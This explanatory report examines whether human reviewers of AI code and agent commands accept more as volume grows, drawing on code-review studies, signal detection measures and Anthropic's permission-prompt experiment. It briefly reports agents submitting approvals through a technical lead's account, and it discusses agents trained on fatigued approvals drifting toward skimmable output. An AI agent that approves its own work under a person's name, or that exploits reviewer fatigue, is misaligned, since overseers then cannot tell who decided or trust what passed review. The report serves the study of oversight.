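# Do human reviewers accept more AI output as the volume rises?

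## What does it mean for human review to drift toward acceptance?

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced before it takes effect. Software teams apply it to AI-written code, hospitals to AI-assisted diagnoses, and the makers of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line) to actions that could do damage. People in the field call this keeping a "human in the loop". Review is attractive because AI systems make mistakes, and a competent person should stop the serious ones.

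Human review works only as long as the reviewer keeps stopping bad outputs. Some researchers and AI companies argue that as the AI produces more, the reviewer checks less and accepts more. They mean at least three different things by "more". People usually support the claim by citing the share of outputs that reviewers approve, but this is weak evidence for any of these meanings.

### The review loop

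In any review loop, the AI produces an output, and a person looks at it with whatever information the interface offers, then accepts, rejects or edits it. An accepted output takes effect, while a rejected one goes back to the AI or is discarded. The person then moves on to the next output.

For example, a coding agent writes a fix for a bug and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a code base that someone reviews before it goes in. The reviewer reads the changed lines, perhaps runs the tests, and then approves the change, asks for a different one, or repairs it by hand. After approval, someone merges the change into the software.

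The review loop is much faster for an agent's commands. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, used to show every user a permission prompt by default, asking for approval before it ran a command or modified a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced auto mode as the new default for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. In this mode, software screens the commands in the user's place. Where the prompts remain, the user reads a line of text and presses a key, and the command runs at once. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports about agents and their users' files, found that a session can include hundreds of these prompts. The prompts may also give the user little information. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but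 approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 of the 290 reports, actions went through on automatic approval, because some users would rather accept the risk than answer all the prompts. Automatic approval is the end point of any drift toward acceptance, since every action is approved and none is reviewed.

### Three meanings of "volume"

Human review drifts toward acceptance if a reviewer becomes less likely to reject a bad output as the volume of output rises. "Volume" can mean exposure, the number of a system's outputs the reviewer has reviewed over weeks or months. It can also mean load, the number the reviewer must handle per hour or day, or position within a session, the number the reviewer has already gone through in that session.

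Load, exposure and position in a session can easily vary independently. A developer in the first week with a new agent may have a heavy load but almost no exposure. A veteran who reviews three pull requests a day has high exposure and a light load, and never gets far into a session. The remedies also differ. A night's sleep resets position but not exposure. Adding a second reviewer halves the load but doesn't reset the position of someone already on the three-hundredth prompt of the afternoon.

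A finding about load, position or exposure is not evidence about the other two, though writers on the subject often conflate them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does so in its account of "oversight saturation". It names agents' throughput, which is a matter of load, as a main cause. It then attributes the damage partly to decision fatigue from repeated approval requests, which is a matter of position, and partly to overseers' loss of skills over time, which is a matter of exposure. All of these explanations may be true, but testing them would take three different experiments.

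### Who makes the claim

The fullest statement of this idea is *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), an August 2026 position paper by two researchers at the AI company Hugging Face and one at the research institute Data & Society. Their thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer".

A person using an AI agent has to get a task done and police the agent at the same time. The agent keeps asking for permission, the user keeps granting it, and eventually the user stops paying attention to what is on the screen. The industry already calls this "approval fatigue". The agent's reasoning, plans and tool use, which a conscientious overseer would have to follow, also arrive faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues add a slower process, in which overseers lose the skills they need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony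 of automation", in which operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are least fit to step in at the rare moment when it matters. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same of people who oversee agents, and cite studies of weaker critical thinking, lost skill and reduced vigilance among people who use AI regularly.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat users' approvals as a sign of quality when they train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads fluently, training on those approvals will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will make the next round of review even weaker.

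One objection they consider is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions partway through a plan already running. They add that agents are changing too fast for users to catch up. Another objection is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. They respond that users rarely engage with every detail and that explanations can lead users to trust an agent more than they should. A third objection is that well-aligned agents will need no overseer, to which they answer that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would take.

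These replies are reasonable, but the paper relies on other people's studies, and much of the work it cites concerns whether people who lean on AI get worse at the work itself. For instance, it twice cites a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different task from reviewing an agent's commands. Skill loss develops slowly with exposure, while approval fatigue supposedly sets in within an afternoon, and a reviewer could suffer from either without the other.

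Other writers put the claim in terms of workload. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the material persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity, and expects this wherever anyone may submit work, output is easy to produce and the supply of reviewers grows slowly. In science, the number of indexed articles was outgrowing the number of active researchers even before generative AI became widespread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that sheer quantity may overwhelm human overseers long before AI produces anything too hard for an expert to understand. This version of the claim assumes very little about psychology, since even an alert reviewer with eight hours to do sixteen hours' worth of reading will skip half of it. Whether the skipped half is accepted or waits in a queue depends on the institution.

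*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates drift within a session by comparing two guards, programs that decide which of an agent's actions need a human decision. One guard interrupts its user five times, and the user reads each request with care. The other asks about every action, and by the three-hundredth harmless one its user is clicking "approve" by reflex when a malicious one arrives, so more oversight produces a worse outcome. The paper treats fatigue as obvious, so the story illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it. Companies that sell agents take a similar view. Anthropic writes that people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability when the US standards agency NIST consulted on the security of agents.

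The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, makes a more modest claim about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the reviewer is. Automation bias can exist without drift, which is a rise in acceptance over time. For example, a reviewer who lets through a fifth of the faults on both the first day and the hundredth may well have the bias but has not drifted.

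Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. This assumes that reviewers still notice when something is wrong. The requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the starting dates at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under the product laws in Annex I.

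### Catching, missing and leaning toward yes

Any output that passes through review is either good or bad, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad output** | catch | miss |
| **Good output** | false rejection | correct acceptance |

The approval rate is the share of all reviewed outputs that the reviewer accepts. The catch rate is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that the reviewer rejects. An edit that repairs a fault counts as a catch, and an edit that changes something correct counts as a false rejection. Approvals are easy to count because software can log every click. The other two rates are harder to measure because someone has to know which outputs were bad, and in ordinary work nobody knows that in advance.

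A reviewer may miss faults because they are hard to see or because the reviewer is reluctant to act on a suspicion. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates these two causes, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that human monitoring of AI is a signal detection task. The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of faultiness. Bad outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from good and bad outputs overlap, and the reviewer rejects any output whose impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), measures how far apart the two groups of impressions are for this reviewer. The criterion, or c, is the position of the threshold, which is how much evidence of a fault the reviewer needs before rejecting an output.

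d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who rejects good and bad outputs at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whether strict or lax. A negative c means a readiness to reject, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains for overseers of AI, and a positive c means a lean toward acceptance.

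*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the same formulas to test how well people check AI-assisted work, and describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. It requires counting false rejections as well as catches, because someone who rejected everything would get full marks on a test that scored only catches. In a small test, a reviewer might catch all ten faults, and z is infinite for a catch rate of 100%. The usual correction adds a half to the number of catches and one to the number of faults, which turns ten out of ten into about 95%.

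In these terms, drift toward acceptance means that c rises with volume. A fall in d′ is a different ailment.

### Why a rising approval rate proves little

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 0.4. If 400 of 2,000 outputs (20%) are bad, the reviewer rejects 320 of those and 80 of the 1,600 good ones. The reviewer accepts the remaining 1,600 outputs, an approval rate of 80%.

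Now the developer releases a better model, and only 100 of the next 2,000 outputs are bad, or 5%. The reviewer works as before, rejecting 80 of the bad outputs and 95 of the 1,900 good ones, and accepts the other 1,825. The approval rate rises from 80% to about 91% solely because the model improved.

A reviewer who had gone slack could produce the same figure. Leave the share of bad outputs at 20% and the sensitivity at 2.5, and let the criterion rise from 0.4 to about 1.45:

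| Per 2,000 outputs | Starting point | Better AI, same reviewer | Same AI, more lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% | 42% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Outputs accepted | 1,600 (80%) | 1,825 (91%) | 1,826 (91%) |
| Bad outputs that take effect | 80 | 20 | 232 |

Approval counts with the better AI and with the more lenient reviewer differ by one, but the number of bad outputs that take effect differs more than tenfold.

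The approval rate can even fall while a reviewer gets worse at telling good outputs from bad. If d′ drops from 2.5 to 1.5 and the criterion stays at 0.4, the reviewer catches only 64% of the bad outputs and rejects about 12% of the good ones. With 20% of outputs bad, the approval rate falls from 80% to 77%. An organisation that tracked only approvals might think the reviewer was becoming more careful.

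A falling catch rate, unlike a rising approval rate, therefore shows decay, provided that the faults are as easy to spot as before. A better model may make only subtle mistakes, and an unchanged reviewer would then catch a smaller share of them. Seeded errors, known faults that a tester places in the review stream, avoid this problem if the tester keeps their difficulty constant. Mitchell and colleagues recommend them and call them canaries. They also suggest tracking whether a user disagrees with an agent less often over time, as a sign of "growing acquiescence rather than improving agent quality", but the arithmetic above shows that a decline in disagreement could by itself mean either. Similarly, the 97% of permission prompts that Claude Code users approve, a figure Anthropic gave when it changed the default, would be alarming if one command in ten were dangerous but unremarkable if one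 in a thousand were.

### What could make a catch rate fall

A real fall in the catch rate can have several causes. Fatigue is a decline in effort or ability caused by prolonged work on any task, and rest reverses it. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, such as a prompt that always looks the same, and the response recovers when the stimulus changes. Trust is the reviewer's belief that this particular system's next output is good, which a long run of good outputs can reasonably strengthen. Shortage of time prevents even a rested, suspicious reviewer from checking properly. Reviewers may also accept output to avoid the effort of rejecting it, which tends to involve writing an explanation or making a repair, while accepting takes one click.

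Fatigue should increase over a session and be gone by the next morning, while time shortage rises with workload. Trust grows with exposure, but habituation can too, so the two are hard to separate in records of everyday work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of how people review code from AI agents, reports results consistent with growing trust, workload and habituation, though it leans toward habituation.

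## Do code reviewers approve more AI-written code as they see more of it?

*Habituation at the Gate*, a preprint from June 2026, is the most direct test of whether reviewers' behavior drifts with exposure. It tracked individual code reviewers as they handled more and more pull requests from AI agents. On average, they approved more and commented less over time. The change is too consistent to be chance, but its meaning is much less certain because of how the study counted approvals and because it did not measure code quality.

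### How the study worked

The study draws on AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that five AI coding agents (GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code) submitted to projects on GitHub, the main hosting site for open-source software. The study includes only projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity) and covers 207 days between January and July 2025. In those projects, 2,494 people reviewed agents' pull requests. The study follows the 400 who reviewed ten or more. They wrote 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 each.

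A reviewer on GitHub can approve a pull request, request changes, or leave comments without a verdict. The authors sorted each person's reviews by date and compared the earlier half with the later half. They also divided each history into tenths and pooled the corresponding tenths across reviewers. "More" here therefore means accumulated exposure. The authors conclude in favour of habituation "under growing workload", but they had no measure of workload because they did not count how many reviews each person faced per day.

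Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change. The probability of so lopsided a result by chance is below one in a million, but the average shift was only about a quarter of the standard deviation between reviewers, so people differed from one another far more than the group moved. The tenths show a steeper climb:

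| | First tenth of each history | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Reviews that only comment (the remainder) | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Change requests fell from 11.2% to 5.6% between the first and last tenths. The paper gives the same figures for the early and late halves, but its results for the tenths imply a smaller fall between the halves, from about 9% to 7%. The median time from opening a pull request to a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

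### Approvals per review

The approval rate is only about a third because it is the share of reviews, not of pull requests, that end in approval, and one pull request can go through several reviews. Suppose a reviewer comments on one pull request twice before approving it in a third review, then comments on the next pull request only once before approving it. The approval rate rises from 33% for the first to 50% for the second, although the reviewer accepted both and has not necessarily become more lenient.

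The table suggests that something like this may have happened. Approvals rose by 14.5 points, but only 5.6 of those points came from a fall in the share of change requests. The other 8.9 came from a fall in the share of reviews that only commented, which are not rejections.

Merge rates offer a cross-check because they count pull requests rather than reviews. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 closed AIDev pull requests that had drawn at least one review or comment from someone other than their creator. Copilot's merge rate stayed level, although its reviewers show the largest rise in approvals in *Habituation at the Gate*. Devin's merge rate climbed from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, but the change in approvals among its reviewers is too small to distinguish from zero. The two studies filtered the data differently, so they need not match exactly,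 but the Copilot mismatch is what one would expect if reviewers were reaching the same decisions in fewer rounds. If a pull request gets one approval, cutting its reviews from five to four raises the share of reviews that approve from 20% to 25%. Copilot's reviewers had room to cut rounds, since its pull requests drew 4.94 reviews each on average, against 1.39 for Codex.

### Fewer comments and longer waits

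The authors' main evidence that reviewers put in less effort is the drop in comments. The more a reviewer's approvals rose, the more their comments tended to fall (rank correlation −0.556, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation). Reviewers whose approvals rose by more than ten points left 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while those whose approvals barely moved commented about as much as before. The authors argue that a reviewer who had simply come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as closely as ever.

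Part of this correlation is built in, because someone who approves a change usually has little left to object to. A reviewer who approves more often will therefore seem to comment less. The published figures put a rough upper limit on this effect. If approvals had no inline comments, the other 72.1% of reviews in the first tenth must have averaged 1.40 comments each to produce the overall average of 1.01. If that 1.40 stayed constant while the share of these other reviews fell to 57.6%, the overall average in the last tenth would be 0.81, close to the observed 0.79. Approvals do have some comments, so the true effect is smaller. But the published figures don't separate comments by verdict, so the fall in comments is weak evidence of a fall in effort.

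The number of comments is an uncertain measure of scrutiny. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) sorted people's comments on agents' pull requests in AIDev and found that 28% were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a formatting failure. In projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, such instructions were under 2% of the comments on the human-written ones. A reviewer who reads just as closely will therefore leave fewer comments when an agent needs fewer instructions.

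The longer wait is even harder to interpret. It is measured from when the pull request opens to when the review arrives, so it includes the time the request sat unread and, for a second or third review, the time the agent spent revising. The authors suspect that reviewers had longer queues and spent less time inspecting. Longer queues are plausible, but we can't tell from a 13.5-hour wait how long the inspection took.

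### Is it the agent, the reviewer or the date?

The authors acknowledge that the agents may have improved during 2025, and they tried several ways to separate that effect from a change in the reviewers.

They began by splitting the results by agent:

| Agent | Repeat reviewers | Early approvals | Shift in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
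| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only Copilot's interval excludes zero. The authors suggest that Copilot's shift was largest because it was the most mature agent of the period, but its pull requests begin only on 19 May 2025 in the data that Pinna and colleagues used. Most of the clear evidence for drift therefore comes from people's first ten weeks or so with one agent.

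Among people who had reviewed code from more than one agent, approvals rose by 9.8 points for Copilot, 9.4 for Codex and 8.7 for Devin, but fell by 10.3 for Cursor, based on ten cases. The authors attribute the similar rises to a general tendency in reviewers, because the shifts should have differed if only one agent had improved. This is a fair inference, but the data are thin, as they acknowledge, with 75 pairings of a reviewer and an agent. The results would also look the same if Copilot, Codex and Devin had all improved at a similar rate.

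The researchers then collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved in 30.7% of their reviews of agents' code and 37.8% of their reviews of human code. By June, the approval rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' code was about ten points higher. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, they would have approved more human code too, so the rise was specific to AI-written code.

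This control has weaknesses too. It compares whole populations month by month rather than tracking individual reviewers, because only 26 reviewers had enough data in both periods. The mix of agents also changed. In the sample of Pinna and colleagues, Devin is the only agent present before late February, so the January figure probably describes Devin alone while the July figure combines five agents. The drop for human code may have occurred because developers gave routine jobs to agents and kept the difficult changes for themselves, which would make the results for human and AI code diverge even if reviewers' standards stayed the same. Approval depends heavily on the kind of task. Pinna and colleagues found that maintainers merged 82% of agents' documentation changes but 66% of their new features.

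The authors also tested whether approvals rose with experience or with the date. They fitted a logistic regression, a model of how the odds of approval change, for each of 343 reviewers. (They left out the other 57 because their verdicts never varied; 52 of them never approved anything.) The coefficient for experience averaged +0.11 and was positive for 65% of reviewers. The coefficient for the date averaged −0.007 and was positive for 46%. The authors conclude that experience drives the trend. But a reviewer's count of past reviews can only rise over time, so the two predictors increase almost together, and a typical history of 17 reviews provides very little data for separating their effects. If the agent improved each month, the resulting rise in approvals could easily look like an effect of experience. Comparing the sizes of the coefficients also means little unless the authors put reviews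 and days on a common scale, which the paper does not mention.

The pull requests stayed the same size over the period, but the quality of the code in them could have changed.

### Habituation or trust?

The two controls support different explanations. Similar drift across agents suggests a trait of the reviewer, such as habituation, while drift confined to AI-written code suggests that the reviewer has come to trust AI code in particular. The results can be reconciled in at least two ways. Reviewers may have come to trust coding agents as a class after good experiences with one or two, or they may have habituated to the look of agents' pull requests, if these resemble one another more than they resemble a colleague's.

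The authors favor habituation over trust because comments fell as approvals rose. Apart from the arithmetic problem, this assumes that trust doesn't reduce inspection, but it usually does. People who trust a supplier check fewer of its deliveries, so greater trust would also lead to fewer comments.

If habituation caused the rise in approvals, a reviewer who switched from Copilot to an unfamiliar agent should have become stricter again for a while, even if the new agent's code was just as good. The study did not test this. It also did not measure code quality, and the authors concede that the rise was rational if agents really improved. The data show that approving reviews became more common, but not whether reviewers let through a larger share of bad code.

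### The wording of the comments

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026), by two of the same authors and a new colleague, examines whether habituation shows in reviewers' language, perhaps before it shows in their approvals. It uses the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews, so its finding that approvals rose is not an independent replication. It also describes the trend for human-written code more cautiously, as having no clear direction.

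They examined 10,104 inline comments on four measures:

- variety of vocabulary
- Shannon entropy, which is low when a comment uses few different words
- technical specificity, meaning how often a comment names files, lines or identifiers in the code
- constructiveness, meaning whether a comment contains a question, a piece of code or an instruction such as "rename"

None of the four measures declined as reviewers gained experience, and on each one about as many reviewers went up as went down. Comments averaged about 17.5 words in both the first tenth and the last, so words per review fell in the June study because reviewers left fewer comments of much the same kind. This fits poorly with the idea that reviewers were reviewing with little care, though it could also fit reviewers who skip some pull requests and read the rest properly.

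The authors had expected language to deteriorate before approvals rose. They tested the order with Granger causality, which measures whether one series' past helps predict another beyond what the second series' own past predicts. Changes in approvals predicted later changes in technical specificity at all four time lags they tried. The reverse held at only one lag, and not after they corrected for the number of tests. Granger causality shows prediction rather than cause, and technical specificity had no overall trend to explain, so the result mainly counts against using the wording of comments as an early warning.

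Yu and colleagues did find that individual reviewers' style changed. They converted each comment into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. Reviewers' later comments were further from their earlier ones than they would be if the same comments were randomly reshuffled, but the changes had no common direction. Comments written in the same week also tend to concern the same piece of software, so the earlier and later halves of any reviewer's history would differ somewhat even if their style stayed the same.

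The authors trained a small neural network on these embeddings to guess whether five consecutive comments came from the later half of a reviewer's history. Its F1 score, which combines the share of "late" guesses that are right with the share of late cases found, was 0.74. Always guessing "late" scores 0.71. The network labelled 88% of the late cases as late, but also about 62% of the early ones. The authors propose this kind of measure for monitoring habituation, which seems premature. Even a perfect score would show only that reviewers' comments change over time, because the labels don't measure how carefully anyone was reading.

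### Are more pull requests going through unreviewed?

Approval rates leave out pull requests that nobody reviews, although merging one is the clearest case of unchecked acceptance. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's popular projects, and visible human involvement in only 16%. They counted any pull request without comments as unreviewed, so the 61% includes silent approvals. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, human involvement was nearly the same for each, at about 30% and 31%, so low involvement was not unique to AI-written code.

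The trend since then goes against the drift claim. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, traced 2,860 GitHub projects up to February 2026, seven months after AIDev ends. More than half of the agent pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of roughly 14% for human-written pull requests. They describe this trend as the opposite of the habituation result.

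The two findings can both be true, since maintainers may review more pull requests while judging each one more leniently. The findings may also be connected. If maintainers at first reviewed only the changes that worried them and later reviewed nearly everything, the average reviewed change would have become safer, and approvals would have risen even if maintainers were just as careful as before. AIDev overlaps with the period of falling neglect for only about three months, so this could explain at most part of the rise.

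Agarwal and colleagues also give some reason to doubt that the longer waits are specific to agents' code. In these projects, the median time to merge agents' pull requests grew from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026, but the median for human-written ones also grew, from about five hours to eight.

Their own figures depend heavily on who counts as a reviewer. Averaged across projects, 40% of agents' pull requests involved only the person named on the request, typically the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with about 22% of human-written ones. Independent review has become more common if the agent is considered the author and that developer an independent reviewer, but it has declined sharply if the agent is considered a tool and the developer is reviewing their own work. Even an approval recorded under someone else's name may not be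 a person's decision. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes a start-up where agents submitted approvals through the technical lead's account, so the record could not show who had decided.

### How closely do people look?

Several comparisons at a single point in time suggest that reviewers give AI-written code more attention than human code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human-written ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, which found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said they were more likely to withhold approval of AI-written code when they were still unsure about it, though they may be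 less careful when busy than they report. None of these results shows whether the extra attention fades as reviewers see more AI-written code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* tracks reviewer attention over time. It compares merged pull requests from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects in two periods: early 2024, before coding agents were common, and the nine months to June 2026. Among pull requests with no detected AI use, the share reviewed by someone other than their author held steady at about 80%. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

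Comments per line fell much more. By June 2026, reviewers left 36% as many comments per thousand changed lines on AI-assisted pull requests as reviewers had left in early 2024, and 46% as many on the rest. The authors interpret this as a sign of reduced attention. Over the same period, though, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers who wrote the same number of comments as before on 2.8 times as much code would leave about 35% as many per line, so the growth in code could roughly account for the decline even if reviewers' effort held steady. Comments per line also fell on pull requests with no detected AI use, though some of these surely contained undetected AI-written code.

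### Review inside one company

The clearest evidence of thinner review comes from a single firm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the internal records of a mid-sized software company, covering 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By the end of the study period, the monthly volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

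| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review containing a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer. It seems that people could do only a fixed amount of careful reviewing and met most of the extra demand by clicking "approve", and that the company sent much of the rest to automated reviewers.

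This supports the broad claim that review gets less thorough as AI output grows, but it is weak evidence about exposure, because the reviewers were seeing more AI-written code and had more to review at the same time. They also did not review AI-written changes more leniently than others. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target took effect, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, with no difference in the number of rounds. If familiarity with AI code had made reviewers less careful with it, those pull requests would probably have drawn fewer comments and merged faster. The comparison is weaker toward the end, when about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label, leaving few others to compare them with.

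### What happened to the code afterwards

Faults get past the people who merge agents' code. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran a code-quality checker on 1,210 bug fixes by agents in AIDev, before and after the merge, and found that getting merged was not a reliable sign of quality. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that received no comments. Maintainers merged these even though they substantially increased code complexity and other quality problems. But neither study compares earlier merges with later ones, so neither is evidence that reviewers approve more AI-written code as they see more of it.

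He and colleagues have before-and-after data from their company. The share of pull requests that were reverts, in which a developer undoes an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than to open a new feature there. If reviewers had gone from stopping many faulty changes to stopping fewer, one would expect more reverts and more repairs soon after merging.

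This is some indirect evidence against a collapse in the catch rate. Automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, and a growing volume of pull requests lowers the share of reverts. Reverts also don't reflect faults that take months to surface, or code that works but that nobody on the team understands any more. He and colleagues therefore claim only that quality did not drop suddenly.

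## Do people stop catching an AI agent's dangerous actions?

None of the code-review studies placed known faults among the pull requests, so none measured what share of faults reviewers catch. Anthropic ran such a test with agents' commands and published it in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Paid testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. They missed most of them even early in a session, and they seem to have missed more later on.

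Judging commands is a different job from judging code, though the same developer often does both. A command can delete a folder or upload a password without leaving a trace in the code the agent delivers. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), there is little research on whether careful code reviewers are equally careful with an agent's permission prompts. The rise in approvals that *Habituation at the Gate* found among code reviewers is therefore a poor guide to how people respond to permission prompts.

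### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 people through a research vendor for a coding study. It describes them as professional testers in its post and as developers in a chart caption. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the participant approved it, but nothing dangerous ran even if they did.

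The testers rejected the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%. With this many people, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. Auto mode's classifier, the AI model that screens commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

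| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Some commands were probably harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous. The testers would also have added little protection beyond the classifier, since including their rejections raises the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

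A catch rate is hard to interpret without a false rejection rate, and Anthropic did not publish one for the testers. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real work. It wrote then that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured typical testers, and few of them can have been that careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to high-stakes production systems themselves, which makes sense only if people check much more carefully when they know the stakes are high.

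### How much of the failure is decline?

Even early in a session, the testers approved most dangerous commands, catching about 17% of them. After 50 or more prompts, they caught about 5%, a fall of more than two-thirds, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

If every tester had kept to the early rate, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143. The decline accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. Testers would still have missed five out of six dangerous commands if rest breaks had restored them all to the early rate.

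However, a developer who has approved thousands of harmless prompts in earlier months may already be approving them by reflex when a session starts. In that case, earlier exposure caused part of the 83%, and a comparison within one session would not reveal it. Anthropic did not break the results down by how much the testers had used coding agents before. The ideal comparison group would be people who had never seen a permission prompt.

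The poor start may also have little to do with volume. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports, and in 31 of them a prompt displayed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files. A person who can't tell what a shell command will do is as likely to miss the danger on the first prompt as on a later one.

### Did the testers change, or did the group?

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the command's position or whether all sessions were equally long. The testers who got past 50 prompts may have been the faster clickers.

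Anthropic's figures, a catch rate of 17% in the first 50 prompts and 5% later, could arise without any tester becoming less careful. Suppose that 800 testers work slowly, finish before their 50th prompt and catch 25% of dangerous commands. Another 800 click quickly, see 80 prompts each and catch 5% throughout. If each session contains one dangerous command at a random point, 500 of the fast testers see it within their first 50 prompts and 300 see it later. The early catch rate is then 225 out of 1,300, or 17%, and the late rate is 15 out of 300, or 5%.

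Anthropic also published no group sizes or confidence intervals for the two rates. If the late group had 300 testers, the 95% confidence interval around its 5% rate would be about 3% to 8%, well below the early rate. If it had only 40, the interval would be about 1% to 16.5%, and chance could explain much of the difference between the two rates.

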